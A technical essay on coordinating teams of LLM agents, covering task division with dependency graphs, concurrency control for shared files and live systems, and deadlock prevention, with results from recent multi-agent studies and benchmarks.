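In June 2025, two AI companies published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other. Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that every action an agent takes contains unstated decisions, and that agents working in parallel make decisions that conflict. If two agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one may draw a background in the style of Super Mario while the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Showing both agents the original request doesn't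 solve this, because neither can see what the other is deciding. Yan recommended a single agent that works step by step, with another model to summarise its history on very long jobs.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends out subagents to search for information in parallel. On the company's own research test, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent. On a public test of web research, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% improvement may come from using more tokens. Kim and colleagues measured a much smaller gain in web research with a fixed budget, which is consistent with this explanation, although the tests and models differed.

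The two companies agreed on more than the titles suggest. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because its parts depend on each other, and Yan approved of subagents that only answer questions. Anthropic had also seen vague instructions cause trouble. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, a format for the result, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

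Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that teams can work well if only one agent writes and the others advise it. An agent that reviews Devin's code finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best without the coding agent's context, an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Two agents that both write need to know each other's decisions, but a reviewer that reads the coding agent's decisions first may accept the mistakes in them. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and they show that a reviewer finds bugs but don't show that a second agent is the cheapest way to find them.

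Yan still calls unstructured swarms of agents "mostly a distraction". The evidence since 2025 mostly supports his caution about parallel writing. Pairs of coding agents did worse than a single agent in the CooperBench experiment, and so did all four kinds of team that Kim and colleagues tested on software repair tasks. But one large project shows that many agents can write at once if the job has the right structure.

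### The Fermat proof and its dependency graph

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof, which Anthropic published in September, uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that developed the platform the agents later used.

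The platform, Prove2Me, kept a dependency graph, in which arrows link each statement to the smaller statements its proof needs. Martin and colleagues explain that any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and others could ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Each statement was in a separate file from its proof, so agents could use a statement while another agent was still proving it. Plain-language descriptions helped agents find and reuse existing results.

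A dependency graph is only useful if it is accurate. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone began to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. They also corrected estimates. One agent had estimated that a piece of the proof would take a few days, but on the fourth day another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project expected to take months.

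The graph may not be the only reason for the success, because Prove2Me also sped up proof checking and made results easier to find. The 1,000-agent team described earlier, which used a newer model, managed without the platform. Mathematics also has an advantage over most work, because a formal statement specifies exactly what a proof must deliver and a program can check whether it does. In ordinary software, tests cover only part of what the customer wants, and agents can write code that passes them while disagreeing about the rest.

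### A procedure for dividing a job

For a job such as adding invoices to a web shop, the first step is to list the tasks and draw an arrow from each task to those that depend on its result.

| Task | Hours | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A. Decide the invoice format | 1 | – |
| B. Build the invoice page | 3 | A |
| C. Calculate the taxes | 3 | A |
| D. Send invoices by e-mail | 2 | A |
| E. Test everything together | 1 | B, C, D |

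One agent needs ten hours. The longest chains, A–B–E and A–C–E, each take five, so no team can be more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law gives a higher limit, 2.14 times as fast with three agents, because it assumes that the eight parallel hours divide evenly. Tasks also depend on each other if they use the same name, format or rule. If one agent is renaming a function that another agent's invoice page calls, the graph needs an arrow between the two tasks, even though they change different files.

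The next step is to count the hand-offs. With a separate agent for each task there are six, three from A and three to E. If one agent does A, B and E while two others do C and D, there are only four, and the job still takes five hours. Mieczkowski and colleagues' program kept chains together in the same way. If each hand-off takes 20 minutes and has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious misunderstanding, the team needs 5 hours 40 minutes instead of ten hours. The chance of at least one such misunderstanding is 19%, compared with 26% for six hand-offs.

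The graph then suggests an arrangement:

- If most of the work lies on one chain, use one agent.
- If the parts are separate questions, use an orchestrator with workers that read and report but don't change anything.
- If several agents must write, agree first on how their parts will fit together. Then let a program assign tasks whose dependencies are complete, give each agent an isolated workspace and check the results automatically.
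- If agents are searching a large area and one agent's miss won't harm the others, let them choose where to look and share what they find.
- If speed matters less than catching mistakes, use one writer and a reviewer that starts without the writer's context.

Running one agent on the same job before building the team gives a baseline for success, time and token use. Anthropic began testing its research system with about 20 typical questions, which is enough to notice a rise in success from 30% to 80% but not from 50% to 60%, a difference of only two questions. The single agent should also get a run with as many tokens as the team will use. Otherwise, an improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work.

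## Keeping shared files and data consistent

Even when a job is divided carefully, some agents will read files or data that others are changing. An agent can then base its work on outdated information, or overwrite another agent's work without either noticing. Database engineers developed remedies for both problems decades ago, but they designed them for programs that need the data for milliseconds, while agents can need it for minutes.

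### Stale reads and lost updates

In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since the first agent read it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of a travel system. One agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June, although no program has crashed and both agents have done what they were told.

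In a lost update, one agent's change silently overwrites another's. Suppose two agents open the same file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and each saves the whole file. The second save restores the old text of the function that the other agent changed. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, using one of the project's own tests.

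Both problems are likely when an agent reasons for a long time, and even more likely when it also reads a lot of data. Agents often search an entire project or list every service on a system before they act. Suppose an agent relies on ten files, and other agents change each file once an hour on average. During five minutes of reasoning, each file has an 8% chance of changing, but the chance that at least one of the ten changes is 1 − e^(−10 × 5/60), or 57%.

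Measured rates of stale reads vary widely between workloads. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents planned a data pipeline together, each writing one component and reading all four. Without any protection, 590 of 639 writes (92%) relied on an outdated version of another agent's component. Three other workloads had rates of 1%, 35% and 100%, but Khan designed the 1% workload to produce few stale reads and the 100% workload to produce many. The rate depends mainly on how much the agents' work overlaps, so none of these figures shows how common stale reads are in ordinary use.

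### Serializability

Serializability is the strictest common definition of consistency. It requires a group of agents to produce the same result as if they had run one at a time, in some order.

Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent A sets x to half of y, and agent B sets y to half of x. If A runs first, the result is x = 4 and y = 2. If B runs first, the result is x = 2 and y = 4. But if both agents read before either writes, both numbers end up as 4, which neither order produces.

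Drawing arrows between the agents makes this easier to check in larger cases. An arrow runs from A to B if B read or overwrote something A had written, or if A read something before B changed it. If the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable. Here A read y before B changed it, and B read x before A changed it, so arrows run in both directions and form a loop. A loop strongly suggests that the run is not serializable but doesn't prove it, because the final values may still happen to match those of a one-at-a-time order.

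Serializability rules out only the errors that come from agents' operations overlapping. If two agents would make mistakes working one after the other, they can make the same mistakes in a serializable run.

### The canary case

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on a group of machines. Each service on it runs from an image, a packaged copy of its software. A faulty update had put a wrong image on three services, including one called geo. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to use geo's current image to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of geo that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

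| Seconds | What happens | What the agent now believes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three services have a wrong image | – |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services | Three services need repair |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | This is the image to copy |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary with the wrong image | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services | The incident is over |

Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the new canary, but A decided it wasn't part of the incident. Because no copies of the canary were running yet, it would trigger no alarm until the next release sent real users to the faulty software.

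This state could not arise if the agents ran one at a time, in either order. If A ran first, B would copy the repaired image to the canary. If B ran first, A would find the canary as a fourth service with a wrong image and repair it.

Giving the agents separate areas to write in would not have helped, because they already had them. A changed only existing services, and B only created a new one. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of course slides, has a stricter test that also covers reading. If R is everything an agent reads and W everything it writes, two tasks are independent only if

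W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅

Neither agent may write anything that the other reads or writes. The canary case fails this test in both directions, because A writes geo's image, which B reads, and B adds to the list of services, which A reads. The test is hard to apply in advance because agents often discover what they need to read only as they work.

### Running in turn, dividing files and merging copies

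The simplest remedy is to run the agents one at a time, with each rereading the shared state when it starts. This gives a serializable result by definition but saves no time. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case this way, it took 50.2 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for two uncoordinated agents that got it wrong. The lost time may be acceptable for short tasks or tasks that depend closely on each other.

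Dividing files among agents lets them work at the same time and prevents lost updates, but only if each agent keeps to its own files. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, found that agents often broke an instruction to keep to their own files and silently overwrote each other's work. The division can also be faulty. When a manager agent split programming jobs among four others, 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another task in the files they used, and half showed signs of depending on another task.

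Separate copies enforce the division. The version-control program Git can give each agent a worktree, which is a working copy of the project with its own branch, and merge the branches later. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of merge conflict. In a textual conflict, Git can't combine the changed lines and reports this. In a build conflict, the merged program doesn't compile, and in a semantic conflict, it compiles but behaves wrongly. Git doesn't check for build or semantic conflicts, so only compiling and testing the merged program can reveal them.

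Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested separate copies in a system called CAID. A manager agent draws a dependency graph and assigns tasks to "engineer" agents, each with its own worktree. Engineers must test their work before submitting it. If a merge fails, the engineer that submitted the change fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again. They compared CAID with a single agent and with engineers that shared one folder and relied only on instructions not to interfere with each other's work. All three setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

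| Score out of 100 | One agent | Shared folder | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Rebuilding Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Separate copies scored highest on both tests, but they cost about twice as much as one agent on the papers and four times as much on the libraries. They also took 15% longer on the papers and more than twice as long on the libraries, partly because the merges still happened one at a time. On the libraries, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four.

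When agents work on separate copies, they don't discover conflicts until they have finished. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes finding some conflicts earlier by having agents declare what they intend to change and what they are relying on. An ordinary program checks for incompatible declarations before it accepts any risky change, but it can only catch what the agents think to declare. Some shared state is also unsuited to separate copies. A team can't usefully copy a running cluster or a live customer database, change the copy and merge it back, as it can with a folder of code.

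### Locks and checks before writing

When agents must work on the same live state, the traditional solution is a lock, which stops others from using a resource until its holder releases it. An agent takes a read lock before reading, which it can share with other readers, and a write lock before writing, which excludes all other agents. In the standard method, two-phase locking, an agent keeps its locks until it finishes its work.

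This works badly for agents that read widely and think slowly. In the canary case, both agents began by reading much of the cluster. Each then needed to change something the other had read-locked, so they deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The software cancelled B's work and made B start again, and the job took 53.1 seconds, longer than running the agents one after the other.

Optimistic concurrency control avoids the waiting by letting agents work without locks. The harness records the version of everything an agent reads and, when the agent finishes, checks whether any of it has changed. If so, the harness discards the agent's work and the agent starts again. In the canary case, B had listed the whole cluster at the start, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. The harness discarded about 32 seconds of B's work, most of which was still correct, and the job took 63.7 seconds.

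Checking before every write, rather than once at the end, reduces the loss. Liu and colleagues built STORM, which does this in a shared folder. Every file has a version number that goes up with each change. STORM accepts an agent's write only if every file the agent has read is still at the version it read. Otherwise, the agent receives the current text, the recent changes and a list of the other files it read that have since changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

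The researchers ran STORM on the Python libraries that Geng and Neubig had used, with four engineers.

| Average score per library | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |

With all three models, checking early worked better than merging late. The gap was widest on libraries whose parts depended most on each other. On those libraries, with Sonnet, agents working in separate copies scored 36.3 and STORM scored 70.9. A single agent scored higher than STORM with two of the three models, but STORM passed more tests in total with every model because it did better on the largest libraries.

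These results also weaken the case for separate copies. Geng and Neubig found that agents working in separate copies did better than a single agent, but here such agents did worse than a single agent with every model. Each team tested its own system and used different models, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

### Notify and repair

A database can't tell whether a change matters to the program that read the old value, so it has to block the program or make it start again. A language model can often judge this for itself. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, relies on that ability:

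1. Before the agents start, the harness ranks them. The final result must match running them one at a time in that order.
2. The agents work at the same time, and their writes take effect immediately. Each write comes with a way to undo it.
3. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the harness notifies the later-ranked agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
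4. If two writes to the same thing arrive in the wrong order, the harness undoes and reapplies them in the ranked order.

In the canary case, A ranked before B. When A repaired geo, the harness notified B that geo's image had changed. B reread it, saw that the change affected only the canary's image, and corrected that image with one command 6.4 seconds after A's write. The job took 32.8 seconds, only one second longer than the uncoordinated run.

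The halving example shows why the ranking is necessary. If each agent were notified of the other's changes, A would halve x, B would respond by halving y, and they would keep responding to each other forever. With A ranked first, A sets x to 4, B is notified and sets y to 2, and A is not notified of B's change. The result is the same as if A had finished before B started.

Each CoAgent tool saves what it would need to undo an action before it acts, because nobody can work out what was in a database after an agent has deleted it. Nobody can undo an e-mail or a payment, so an agent must wait to send either until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

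Lyu and colleagues tested the methods on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to a live cluster. They ran each method ten times on each pair.

| Method | Speed compared with running in turn | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check at the end and retry | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83× the tokens |
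| Notify and repair | 1.4× | 5 of 100 trials failed because an agent misjudged a notification, 1.15× the tokens |

The researchers were testing their own system, and they designed the second task in every pair to conflict with the first. The 13% therefore shows how badly uncoordinated agents can do rather than how they usually do. Locks and retries are also at their greatest disadvantage when conflicts are this frequent.

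CoAgent guarantees serializability only if three assumptions hold. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when it runs alone. Every action must go through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes, so agents cannot use a command line freely. An agent that receives a notification must also recognise whether it matters and repair exactly the affected steps. This last assumption failed in the five unsuccessful trials, which used a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash. A stronger model may do better, but a 5% failure rate would be far too high for payments or access rights.

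Retries added far fewer tokens in Khan's tests than in Lyu and colleagues'. Checking before each write increased token use by about 8% on one workload, with no clear increase on others, while locks used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with one model and 2.3 times with another. The studies probably differ mainly because Khan's agents redid a single step after a conflict, whereas Lyu and colleagues' agents restarted the whole task. Someone who can't build a system like CoAgent can still get part of its benefit by dividing tasks into short steps and checking before each write.

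### When a stale read does no harm

Many changes to a shared file make no difference to an agent that read the earlier version. For example, if one agent adds a line to a log that another has already read, the second agent can usually carry on. A check that blocks every action based on an outdated read therefore blocks harmless actions as well as dangerous ones.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this on sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. In one example, an agent wants to publish a snapshot of some data, which is allowed only if the snapshot has passed validation. The agent has read version 17 of the snapshot's record. The database can check either the version or the condition at the moment it makes the change:

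- Version check: publish only if the record is still at version 17.
- Condition check: publish only if the record still says that validation passed and that nobody has published the snapshot yet.

Both checks block the agent if validation fails, but only the version check blocks it if an auditor adds a note to the record. When the researchers made harmless changes between reading and writing, the version check blocked 80% of the agents' actions and the condition check blocked none. The 80% reflects the researchers' choice of changes, four-fifths of which altered the record's version. Both checks stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered.

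The condition check catches only dangers covered by its list of conditions. In a test of five dangers that weren't on the list, such as a job that starts using a file just before an agent deletes it, the condition check missed all five, while the version check caught the three that changed the record itself.

Even with the missing condition added, the database still deleted the file in all 100 trials in which the job registered its use of the file while the deletion was under way. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record first fixed the problem. This raised the typical deletion time only from about 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds, because neither program held the lock for long. Locks slow agents down mainly when agents hold them while reasoning.

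Zheng and colleagues also found that models sometimes misstate the version they have read. One small model, Phi-4-mini, did so in 43.7% of its proposals. If the record had meanwhile advanced to the number the model gave, the check let an unsafe action through. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three small models, and never when the harness recorded the version itself. After a block, models attempted the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time if they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and its current value.

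The S-Bus experiment shows that strict checking can make agents repeat much of their work. S-Bus is a program between the agents and their shared data. It logs the data each agent requests and rejects the agent's write if any of that data has since changed. It reduced the outdated writes in the data-pipeline task from 590 of 639 to none of 638. But it also rejected about 15 writes for every 16 it accepted, so the agents did almost every step twice. Khan didn't measure whether this improved the plans. In a separate test where each agent wrote its own part, a language model judged the results equally coherent whether the agents had read fresh or stale data.

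When all agents wrote to one shared text, S-Bus made the results worse. The judge found contradictions in every text produced with S-Bus, compared with 85.6% of texts when later writes replaced earlier ones. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contributions, including contributions that contradicted each other. Yan's advice to let only one agent write probably suits a shared text better.

A log of requests also misses information that an agent already has in its context. On coding tasks, 74% of agents' references to shared data had no matching request in the same step. In a later test, a log that kept requests for the whole session covered nearly all references, so a harness should keep its log for as long as the agent keeps its context.

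### Task claims in the C compiler project

Agents can also avoid conflicts by claiming whole tasks. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks without an orchestrator. They used almost 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 worth of tokens. Each agent had its own copy of the code and followed a simple procedure:

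1. Choose a task and create a text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`.
2. Send this file to the shared copy of the project. If another agent has already claimed the task, Git reports a conflict and the agent must choose a different one.
3. Do the work, fetch and merge the other agents' changes, send the result and delete the claim file.

The procedure needs no extra software, and people can read the history of claims in the project's records. Git reports a conflict only if the two claim files have different contents, so each agent should write its own name in the file. Git will also miss a duplicate claim if two agents give the same task different names. For agents on a single machine, the UT Austin slides suggest claiming a task by creating a folder, because the operating system lets only one agent create a folder with a given name.

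A claim of this kind locks a task but not the code that the task affects. Carlini reports that merge conflicts were frequent, though the agents could usually resolve them. The method worked while the agents had many separate failing tests to choose from, but it stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

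Carlini changed the task so that the agents could divide it, because better locks would have made 15 of them wait. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' own compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve one of the selected files. Each agent worked on a different selection, so the agents found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and these needed a further search.

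### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication or coordination are failures of concurrency control, the management of overlapping reads and writes. They limit the claim to systems whose agents share changeable state while reasoning. If they are right, builders of such systems should spend less effort on prompts about teamwork and more on version checks.

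Yang and colleagues got their estimates by reinterpreting other researchers' categories. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Cemri and colleagues, introduces a list of failure modes called MAST and classifies 36.9% of failures as "inter-agent misalignment". Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. But the category also includes agents that ignore what another agent has told them or fail to ask for clarification, and both can happen even when only one agent acts at a time.

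They also attribute 67.1% of the failures in Silo-Bench, the test of agents with divided data, to concurrency. This figure adds the share of runs with premature answers to the share with conflicting answers. The sum is not a share of failures, because the two often occurred together and about half of the runs examined had succeeded. The premature answers came from agents that hadn't collected enough information, not from changing data, so making the agents wait would have helped, but preventing stale reads would not.

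Khan's S-Bus paper cites MAST as evidence that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in one agent framework. But Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* concludes that lists like MAST largely leave out concurrency failures, because current tests rarely make agents compete for shared state. These conflicting readings suggest that MAST's categories are too broad to show how common concurrency failures are.

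Researchers could test directly whether overlap contributed to a failure by repeating the failed run from the same starting point with the agents running one at a time. They would need to repeat each run several times because models vary from run to run. If the failure nearly always disappeared, overlap was probably part of the cause. The ten pairs of tasks in the CoAgent experiment meet this standard, but only because the researchers designed them to conflict. Nobody appears to have applied the test to a representative sample of failures.

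Two experiments described earlier support a narrower version of the claim. In the Django experiment, telling an agent about the other's change usually prevented the failure, but in CooperBench, agents that could exchange messages still broke their promises to each other. Version checks are therefore worth having wherever agents share changeable state, but they won't make agents do what they have agreed to do.

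## Preventing agents from waiting on each other forever

Locks and task claims stop agents from overwriting each other's work, but they can also halt a whole team. If each agent keeps what it has reserved while waiting for something another agent holds, none of them can continue. These deadlocks were common when Lyu and colleagues tested ordinary database locks, because agents held the locks while they reasoned.

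### Four conditions and the wait-for graph

Suppose three agents are updating a web shop. A coder has reserved the code and needs the only test machine. A tester has reserved the test machine and needs the customer database. A database agent has reserved the database and needs the code.

In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani described four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. The web shop meets all of them:

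- Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use each resource.
- Hold and wait: each agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nobody takes a resource away from an agent that still holds it.
- Circular wait: the coder waits for the tester, the tester waits for the database agent, and the database agent waits for the coder.

A wait-for graph shows the circular wait by drawing an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent that holds what it needs. Here the arrows run from the coder to the tester, then to the database agent and back to the coder. If a fourth agent needs the code to write documentation, its arrow points to the coder, but no arrow points to it. It can't continue either, but stopping it wouldn't free the others. Stopping any of the other three would let the rest finish.

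If agents make all their reservations through one program, that program can maintain this graph. Before it lets an agent wait, it follows the arrows from the agent that holds the resource. If the arrows lead back to the agent making the request, waiting would complete a loop. If a resource has several interchangeable copies, such as three test machines, a loop means only that the agents might wait forever, because an agent outside the loop may release a copy.

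The graph leaves out any waiting that agents don't register. For example, a coder may be waiting for a reviewer's approval while the reviewer waits for the coder to answer a question. If both made their requests in ordinary chat messages, the graph has no arrow for either wait.

### The dining philosophers

In 1965, Dijkstra posed a problem that became the standard illustration of deadlock. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right at the same moment, each waits forever for a neighbour to put down the other fork.

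Five philosophers who each flip a coin to decide which fork to take first will all choose the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, while philosophers who reason identically will do so every time. Copies of one model acting at the same moment are therefore the worst case, since at least one of them must choose differently for the group to succeed. Taking turns makes the problem easier because each philosopher can see which forks the others have already taken.

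### What DPBench measured

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on this problem. Each philosopher is a separate agent that sees only its own state and the two forks next to it. At each step, it can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A philosopher who gets both forks eats and then automatically puts them down. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

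The revised version of the study covers five models and a baseline that chooses actions at random. These are the results for five philosophers who can't exchange messages:

| Model | Runs | Deadlock when all act at once | 95% interval | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% | 25% |
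| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% | 0% |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random choice would have, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be due to chance. In one run, three GPT-5.2 agents each decided to follow a "consistent order" and took their right fork first, which caused a deadlock. This was close to a real solution, which is to number the forks and have each agent take its lower-numbered fork first. One agent would then have started with its left fork, preventing the deadlock.

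The researchers then tested several changes with Gemini, the model that deadlocked most:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three or five steps | 85–90% | 0.15–0.27 |
| Instruction to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
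| Instruction to wait sometimes before acting | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule for which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Three rounds of messages eliminated deadlock for Gemini, which changes the conclusions of the study's first version, from February 2026. That version covered only GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. In it, Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded that communication doesn't solve deadlock, because one round of messages raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65%.

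Timing may matter more than the number of message rounds. In the one-round test, agents sent each message together with their action, so neighbours read it one step too late. In the three-round test, agents exchanged all their messages before anyone acted. A single round might also have worked if it had come before the action.

The first version also reported that three philosophers deadlocked more often than five, with GPT-5.2 deadlocking in 95% of runs. The revised version drops the three-philosopher test because even random choices lead to deadlock about 60% of the time in that setup. Its results support the narrower claim that these models often deadlock when they act simultaneously without a rule or a chance to agree beforehand.

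Even this claim rests on small samples. No deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The program also ends a run as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, although any of them could put it down on the next step. The test therefore measures how often agents get into this position without checking whether they could get out of it.

Runs that reach the time limit can also count as deadlocks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute Claude's 60% deadlock rate when taking turns to excessive waiting, which made up about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini. Excessive waiting is also a failure to make progress, but it needs a different remedy from a circular wait.

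The rule that worked best is also less general than its name, "resource ordering", suggests. Under it, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones take their left. This works at a round table but doesn't cover an agent that needs a database and a test machine. The instruction contains the solution, so the test shows only that Gemini can follow it. All the models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

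### Why more philosophers deadlocked less

The fall in the deadlock rate from 90% with five philosophers to 10% with ten is surprising. If each agent independently took its right fork on the first step with probability p, five agents would all do so with probability p⁵. If p⁵ is 0.9, then p is about 0.98, and ten agents would all do so with probability p¹⁰ = 0.9² = 0.81. The expected deadlock rate would then be about 81%, far above the observed 10%.

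This calculation assumes that deadlocks happen on the first step. If the risk were spread evenly over 30 steps, it would be 7.4% per step for five agents and about 0.5% for ten. Ten agents would then have a deadlock rate of about 15% over a whole run, close to the observed figure. But Gemini's groups of five ate so little that most of their runs probably ended early. The agents may therefore have behaved differently at the larger table, perhaps because their instructions stated the number of philosophers. Either way, the result is a poor reason to add agents to a real team, where more agents usually compete for the same few resources.

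### Agents that have never worked together

Agents from different developers may have no chance to agree on a rule in advance. Researchers call cooperation under these conditions zero-shot coordination. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested it with simple games, including one inspired by a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that each tried to let the other through a narrow passage. In that game, two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and must swap places, but one section has room for only one of them.

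When two copies of GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast chose their moves as they went, they failed in at most 2% of 50 runs. Models did worse when they had to write a complete program for the game in advance. When programs by different models were paired, they failed in 17% of tests. Claude Opus 4.5's programs always worked with the partner programs it had written alongside them, but pairs of separately written Claude programs failed in 67% of tests. Only three such pairs were tested, but the result shows that using the same model doesn't guarantee the same convention.

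In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. The researchers added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and roles. Grok's average score improved from −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing, but its failure rate, which includes very slow crossings, rose from 14% to 30%. Each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge first. When both agents are in the same position, the choice of which goes first is arbitrary, so the instruction discouraged the only kind of solution available.

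Hayler and colleagues tested the newest models in their study on only one game, in which a player can send an ambiguous signal for free or pay to show the other player the answer. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 paid 74% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol paid 11% of the time, so newer models don't reliably recognise when they lack a shared convention. It is safer for the program that controls the resource to decide who goes first, for example by admitting the agent with the lower number.

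### Fixed orders and claiming everything at once

Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. When a resource is easy to copy, giving each agent its own copy, such as a separate test machine or copy of the code, removes mutual exclusion. A live customer database usually has to stay shared, so the agents that use it need another way to prevent deadlock.

Making agents request resources in a fixed order prevents a circular wait. Suppose the code is number 1, the test machine number 2 and the database number 3, and an agent may request only a resource with a higher number than any it already holds. In a circular wait, each agent would be waiting for a higher number than it holds, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the loop and yet return to where they started, which is impossible. In the web shop, the program would refuse the database agent's request for the code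 until that agent had released the database.

The program that grants reservations should enforce this order, because an agent may forget an instruction or misapply it, as the three GPT-5.2 agents did. But a fixed order doesn't guarantee that every agent gets a turn. The rule that eliminated deadlock among Gemini's philosophers also distributed meals less evenly than any other change in the table.

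How much this disrupts agents' work depends on how well they can predict what they need. If the database agent has spent two hours on a change before it discovers that it needs the code, it must release the database before it can take the code. It can do so safely only if it can save or undo its work without leaving the database half converted. If other customers' orders already depend on the new format, it may be unable to do either.

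Claiming everything at once removes the hold-and-wait condition. An agent lists all the resources it needs, and the program grants either the whole list or nothing. This suits work that changes the outside world, because the agent doesn't begin until it has everything it needs to finish. But it wastes capacity. If a coding agent works for three hours and needs the test machine only for the last ten minutes, the machine sits idle for two hours and fifty minutes. An agent with a long list may also wait indefinitely while others keep taking individual items, unless the program reserves items for it as they become free. And if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs something else, it must save or abandon its work, release everything and make a new claim.

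### Expiring locks and forced release

A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. This limits how long an agent can block others after it crashes or forgets to release the lock. The time limit is hard to choose. A five-minute lease may expire while a healthy agent is still reasoning, but a three-hour lease can block others for up to three hours after a crash. The harness can renew the lease every minute while the agent runs, so the model doesn't have to. But a running agent may still be stuck, so renewal should also depend on some sign of progress.

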